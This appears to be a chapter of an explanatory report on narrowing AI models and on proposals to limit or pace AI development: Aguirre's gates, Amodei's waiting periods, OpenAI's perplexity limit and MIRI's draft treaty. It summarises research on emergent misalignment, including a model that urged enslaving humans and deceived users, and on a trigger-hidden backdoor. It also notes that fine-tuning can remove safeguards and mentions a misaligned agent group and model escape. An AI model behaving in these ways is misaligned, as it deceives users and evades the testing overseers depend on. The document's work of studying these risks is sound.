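General models haven't displaced AlphaFold. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on roughly 170,000 protein structures that biologists had determined over several decades. A general agent that needs an accurate structure will usually run a program like it, since training on text is a poor substitute. Weather forecasting is similar. In results published in 2024, DeepMind's GenCast, which learned from about 40 years of weather records, beat the leading conventional ensemble forecast on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. In chess, a specialised program that runs on a laptop can beat the best human players, while general language models play far worse unless they use such a program.

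The data in these subjects are coordinates, air pressures or board positions, and answers can be scored objectively, so a model gains little from reading more text. Mathematicians write down their methods in the same language as everything else, so a model that reads widely also learns a lot of mathematics. This difference helps to explain the results. Alignment research is closer to mathematics in this respect, and it also needs programming and some understanding of people, so it is a poor subject for a narrow specialist.

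### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A general model may be acceptable if it lacks knowledge of a few dangerous subjects. Developers usually try to suppress that knowledge after training, by teaching the model to refuse questions about those subjects or by disrupting its internal knowledge of them. Anyone who has the weights can often undo this with a little fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep the model from learning the material.

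In one study, researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering text related to biological weapons out of the training data. A list of technical terms flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier then decided which to discard. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computing power. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests, but much worse on questions about the removed subject.

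O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards. But the models could use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Filtering therefore protects much less once a model can search the web, as most agents can.

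Results from other filtering experiments vary widely. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that its filter had lowered a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter cut the model's margin over chance by about a third. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They estimated that filtering made training their largest models about 7,000 times less efficient at teaching medicine. The method worked better as models got larger, which is promising because the models that matter most are far larger than any in these experiments.

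Filters miss some documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by directing what a network learned from biology text into a chosen set of weights, then deleting those weights. What the network learned from biology text that the labels missed tended to end up in the same weights. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a standard method of removing knowledge from a trained model. This might solve the problem Michaud and colleagues found with pruning, because skills are much easier to cut out of a network if developers decide where they will go before training begins.

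Even a narrow model can need its training data filtered. Evo 2 is trained on DNA sequences, and its developers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and it got better at predicting sequences from other such viruses. It could also identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity somewhat better than chance, although the fine-tuning data included no sequences from that virus. This ability was weak, but the filter was less of an obstacle than the *Deep Ignorance* results might suggest. Evo 2's original training had already covered a great deal about genomes in general, so fine-tuning had fairly little to add.

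### When narrow training has broad effects

Developers can also specialise a model by fine-tuning it on one task. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that this can change the model's behaviour well beyond that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant provides code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI.

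Afterwards the model wrote insecure code, as intended. But when the researchers asked it unrelated questions, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave harmful advice or tried to deceive the user. It gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. In the January 2026 *Nature* version, Betley and colleagues reported rates of up to 50% in some models.

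They also ran comparisons to find the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have the effect, and fine-tuning on the same insecure code didn't either when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the flawed code as well as the code itself. One explanation is that a model trained to imitate people can most easily start writing secretly harmful code by imitating a generally malicious person. OpenAI researchers found evidence for this in 2025, when they identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that resembled a "toxic persona" and controlled much of the behaviour.

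The effect can also stay hidden. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular marker. The model then misbehaved more broadly only when the marker was present, so a developer who tested it without the marker would have found nothing wrong.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got the same broad effect by training models on bad medical advice. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in models with only half a billion weights. They then tried to train a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally, and succeeded only by adding a penalty for changes in its answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back towards general misbehaviour, which was easier for these models to learn than giving bad advice only about medicine.

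This doesn't make ordinary specialisation dangerous. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on good radiology reports is doing much the same thing as the researchers who used secure code. The OpenAI researchers mostly reversed the damage with a few hundred harmless examples, so it can be easy to repair. But testing a specialised model only in its own subject isn't enough, because a few bad examples in the training data, or a reward that favours cheating, might alter how it behaves everywhere else.

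### When a subject limit can be expected to hold

Limiting a model to one subject is most reliable when the model never had wider abilities and its inputs and outputs leave no room for them. Nobody can fine-tune a proof checker or a polygenic score into a general assistant. AlphaFold could learn related tasks in biology, but getting it to write legal advice would essentially require training a different model. Limits within a subject are weaker. For example, a DNA model can still learn about viruses that its developers left out of its training data.

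Filtering a general model's training data works best for knowledge that is specialised, easy to recognise in text and hard to work out from everything else. The developer must also control what the model can read during use. Filtering is unlikely to remove persuasion, planning or programming, because a model can learn them from all kinds of ordinary text and many harmless tasks need them. Filtering therefore helps much more against misuse than against loss of control, for which these abilities matter most.

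Pruning and fine-tuning are the least trustworthy ways to make a model narrow, because they start from a model that already has the unwanted abilities. A low score after pruning shows only that the model doesn't currently use an ability. Developers should try to restore the ability, using at least as much data and computing power as an attacker might have, and publish how much it took. Any legal limit on generality would also need this kind of test. Commercial pressure also makes it harder to keep a model narrow, since customers who like a narrow model will often pay for it to do another task.

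For safety research, it may be better to have a general AI do the research and a narrow system judge the results. This works wherever people can state exactly what counts as success, as they could with the Riemann hypothesis. To use it for more of alignment research, people would have to write better specifications. If an AI wrote a specification, someone would still need to check that it matches what people meant.

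## Rules to keep AI limited or to slow its progress

A developer who keeps its models limited has to compete with developers who don't. Some people therefore want governments or the whole industry to impose limits, either by banning the most dangerous kinds of system or by slowing everyone who builds leading models.

### Aguirre's gates

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes to "close the gates" to AI systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, a combination Aguirre considers dangerous. Systems with only one or two of these properties would remain legal under supervision.

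As a backstop, he proposes limits on computing power, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). No AI output could depend on more than 10^27 FLOP in total, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. He roughly estimates that the speed limit corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster running at that speed would reach the total limit in 10^7 seconds, or about four months.

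The chips themselves would help enforce these rules. For example, a chip that answers a signed message within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because the signal can't travel faster than light. Chips could also require a licence that expires after a certain amount of computation, so officials could switch off a model by not renewing its chips' licences.

Because regulation takes years, Aguirre would start with liability. Anyone who builds or runs a system with all three properties would have to pay for the harm it does, even if nobody can prove negligence. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive, small or safe.

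AI systems would then be licensed in five tiers. Tier 0 systems are weak in all three respects and would have no special requirements. Tier 4 covers anything above the computing limits, and these systems would stay prohibited until countries agreed to raise the limits. The table applies Aguirre's definitions to three systems between these tiers. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

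| System | Strong in | Tier | Before training | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold | Intelligence | 1 | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case |
| Self-driving car as good as an expert driver | Autonomy, intelligence | 2 | Registration | Independent audits and an approved safety case |
| Agent built on a leading 2026 model | All three | 3 | An approved safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on risk and an off-switch that nobody can remove |

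The developer of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could dispute the last row and argue for tier 2. Aguirre counts a general model as highly intelligent only if it matches experts across a broad range of tasks, and these agents showed poor judgement, although they did all the engineering for two research papers.

Scientist AI is harder to assign to a tier. It would be general and intelligent but not autonomous, which suggests tier 2. However, Aguirre also counts a system as autonomous if people could easily make it carry out long tasks, and a scaffold might make Scientist AI do so. Putting it in tier 3 would be cautious, but LawZero would then get no regulatory benefit from leaving out agency. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. If so, few of the most powerful systems will qualify for tier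 2.

### Can computing power stand in for ability?

Officials can measure computing power much more easily than intelligence, but the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. Aguirre cites a study in which the amount needed for the same performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^27 FLOP in 2025 would take about 6 × 10^25 three years later. To hold AI at the same level of ability, officials would have to lower the limit on computing power every year, and it would apply to ever smaller clusters. Aguirre accepts that the limit might not stay useful for long.

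Anthropic's proposal for regulation has a similar problem. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that covers models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if their developer also has large AI revenues or research spending. Anthropic wants to eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on what models can do.

Companies could also get around a limit through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Aguirre would add the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's total. If the larger model took 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP and the smaller one took 2 × 10^25, the total would be 1.01 × 10^27, which is over the limit. This works only if regulators know where the training data came from, and a company that secretly collected its data from a competitor's chatbot probably wouldn't report it. Aguirre's accounting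 also leaves out discarded trial models, so a company could train 20 models just below the limit, keep the best and report only that one.

His rules deal better with agents assembled from several permitted models. If a company connects ten specialists that each took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the combined system counts as 2 × 10^27 and is illegal, even though each specialist is legal. But copies of one model share the same training, so only the speed limit restricts how many can work together. The roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident could each have used about 80 H100 chips before they together reached that limit, far more than one agent normally needs.

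A limit on computing power can stop a company from training a vastly larger model, because the data centre it would need is hard to hide. The limit protects much less against what people do with models that already exist.

### Pacing the frontier

Other proposals would limit how fast leading models improve, whatever their type. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Their central request, quoted in Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, was that the government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter, but the signatories didn't specify a limit, so supporting it was easier than accepting one.

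The letter is about automated AI research in particular, which is a sensible target because even a narrow system could drive that feedback loop.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. His two reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident showed what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He worries that within six to twelve months, a similar group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

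Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Carlsmith's "sweet spot", except that Amodei's company would keep building stronger models throughout.

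Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, including during training, and report incidents. Evaluators don't slow progress themselves, but competitors have little reason to believe a promise to slow down if nobody can check it. Amodei then wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, with government help where competition law gets in the way, and democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments after that.

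Anthropic committed to evaluators immediately, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR reported in November that help from AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Even limited access has been useful, because outsiders previously had to guess at the speedup from surveys and counts of code.

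The blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI has since announced that it allows some form of embedded evaluators. But he judges in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies' arrangements fall short of employee-like access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. That is understandable, but the most important facts about self-improving AI may well be trade secrets.

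### What a waiting period would buy

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

The speed limit is the most concrete of these rules. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly better model before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait. The delay would give people time to study each model before it helps build the next.

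The forecaster Eli Lifland estimates the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. The figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
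| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic has promised the 14-day version, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extreme danger, six 14-day waits would total only 12 weeks.

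Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lifland's model predicts that this will put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continued during the delay, so the later training run can use better methods.

Amodei's last principle would stop companies from advancing their AI beyond certain levels of ability until their safety measures catch up. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports an objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, where Lifland also works. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so companies might continue much as before, but with official approval. The project would rather limit the computing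 power companies use for AI research. Auditors could measure that more easily, although they would have to decide which experiments are AI research and which are safety work.

### Perplexity as a speedometer

OpenAI has proposed a different measure. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare how well their base models predict text. The measure is:

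log-perplexity = −average of ln P(actual token | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, and a lower value is better. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Its log-perplexity is about 0.92 and its perplexity is about 2.5, so it is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published figures for its own models, measured on part of its internal code that it had kept out of their training data. The last column converts these figures into a typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

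| Log-perplexity | Model or ability | Typical probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| 0.76 | Groundbreaking mathematical results | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet reached; abilities unknown | About 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity level that none of them will pass until they can monitor AI behaviour better, for instance with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. One advantage over a limit on computing power is that a perplexity limit also covers progress from better training algorithms, which lower perplexity even if computing power stays the same.

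The main weakness of a limit on perplexity is that it ignores what developers do after the initial training. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although almost three years separate them. In that time, OpenAI turned chatbots into reasoning models and agents. The limit would have done little to prevent this change from tool to agent, and it would restrict a predictor like Scientist AI as much as the base model of an agent.

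Companies also use different data and divide text into tokens differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief doesn't consider their scores directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted that other companies' figures weren't available when OpenAI published its own.

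### A draft treaty to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes much further in a draft international agreement from November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. Inspectors would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, but people could keep using existing AI.

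The research ban is meant to stop better algorithms from making computing limits obsolete. However, inspectors would find it much harder to detect banned research than to count chips. The ban could also hinder safety research, much of which involves training models and looking for better methods.

By December 2026, companies had taken some voluntary steps, but the stricter proposals existed only on paper.

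| Proposal | What people would measure | Who would verify it | Progress by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aguirre's gates | Computing power, autonomy, generality and intelligence | Chip companies, regulators and an international agency | Still a proposal |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Undecided | Undecided, with government support | Over 1,300 signatures |
| Amodei's waiting period | Days before a new model helps with AI research | Embedded evaluators and an agency | Anthropic has promised 14 days |
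| OpenAI's common limits | Perplexity and other measures | Undecided | OpenAI has published its scores but set no limit |
| Draft treaty | Training runs, chips and research | International inspectors | No agreement between governments |

### Rivals, open models and lost benefits

The usual objection is that a country or company that slows down will let a rival take the lead. Amodei takes this seriously. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to keep advanced chips from China and make American models harder to steal or distil. Lifland replies that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research first, to gain time and show that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

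Aguirre thinks such an agreement is enforceable because one company makes the machines needed for advanced AI chips and another makes most of the chips. This argument would be weaker if China built its own supply of chips. Chip controls also do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Aguirre would hold these models to the same safety standards as others and assume that users will remove any guardrail they can. But regulators can't recall a model that people have already copied, so an effective rule has to apply before release.

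Slower progress would also delay some of AI's benefits. Keep The Future Human argues that people "may lose surprisingly little", since scientists could still use powerful tools and society could build AGI later, but it accepts that some cures would come later. Those cures would be too late for some patients. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards. The case for waiting therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is. It is stronger for rules that leave today's models in use, as all of these largely do, than for a ban on AI in general.

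### Who controls the brakes?

Officials who can switch off the world's AI chips have a great deal of power. Aguirre concedes that his system could look like the nationalisation of computing, but considers this much safer than a government taking over the most powerful AI itself. He suggests that a chip could require signatures from several authorities, such as three out of five, so that no single one controls it. Authorities could still abuse this power if enough of them cooperated.

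Companies could also shape the rules to suit themselves. In a social media post reproduced by Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI complained that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill. The article says the bill was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says federal law should let states go further, but Anthropic's next lobbying campaign will be better evidence of its intentions than another essay.

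A limit could also create an overhang if chips and algorithms keep improving while it is in force. At the growth rates Cunningham and colleagues cite, the two together would improve roughly a hundredfold in two years. If officials then removed the limit all at once, they could cause the kind of jump they wanted to avoid. To reduce this risk, they could raise the limit in small steps or also limit chip production. A strict limit would probably also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers couldn't test new algorithms at full scale.

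The most immediate obstacle is political. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's first essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The White House has agreed with companies on a voluntary accord and set up a hotline with China for AI incidents, but neither limits how fast AI can advance. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal regulation is in place.

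Fist and Khan suggest preparing now, with policies that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. This is a good way to handle uncertainty about the risk, but it doesn't help if the government refuses to slow AI once it has the means to do so.

### What the rules would have to achieve

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that time matters even if AI does most of the alignment research. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, or half a doubling if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. LawZero hopes to demonstrate its first products in 2027 and would still have to train a predictor at the scale of the leading models after that. Amodei's extra year or two might be enough for that training, but would make no difference to genetic enhancement, which needs more than two decades.

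Rules would have to delay the most dangerous systems by at least a year or two to give limited AI time to help. They would have to cover how companies use models internally, because a model can speed up AI research even if it is never sold. They would also have to bind competitors well enough that a careful company could comply without falling too far behind.

The rules would also have to allow the limited systems themselves. A strict limit on computing power or perplexity could prevent LawZero from training a large predictor, even if it never trained the predictor to act. Regulators could exempt approved safety projects, but they would have to require very good security, since anyone who stole the weights might be able to turn the predictor into an agent.

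Companies would also have to use the time for safety. Anthropic's six-week delay is a modestly encouraging example, since the company says it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Those repairs should make it harder for someone to steal a model or for a model to escape, but they don't make the model better aligned.
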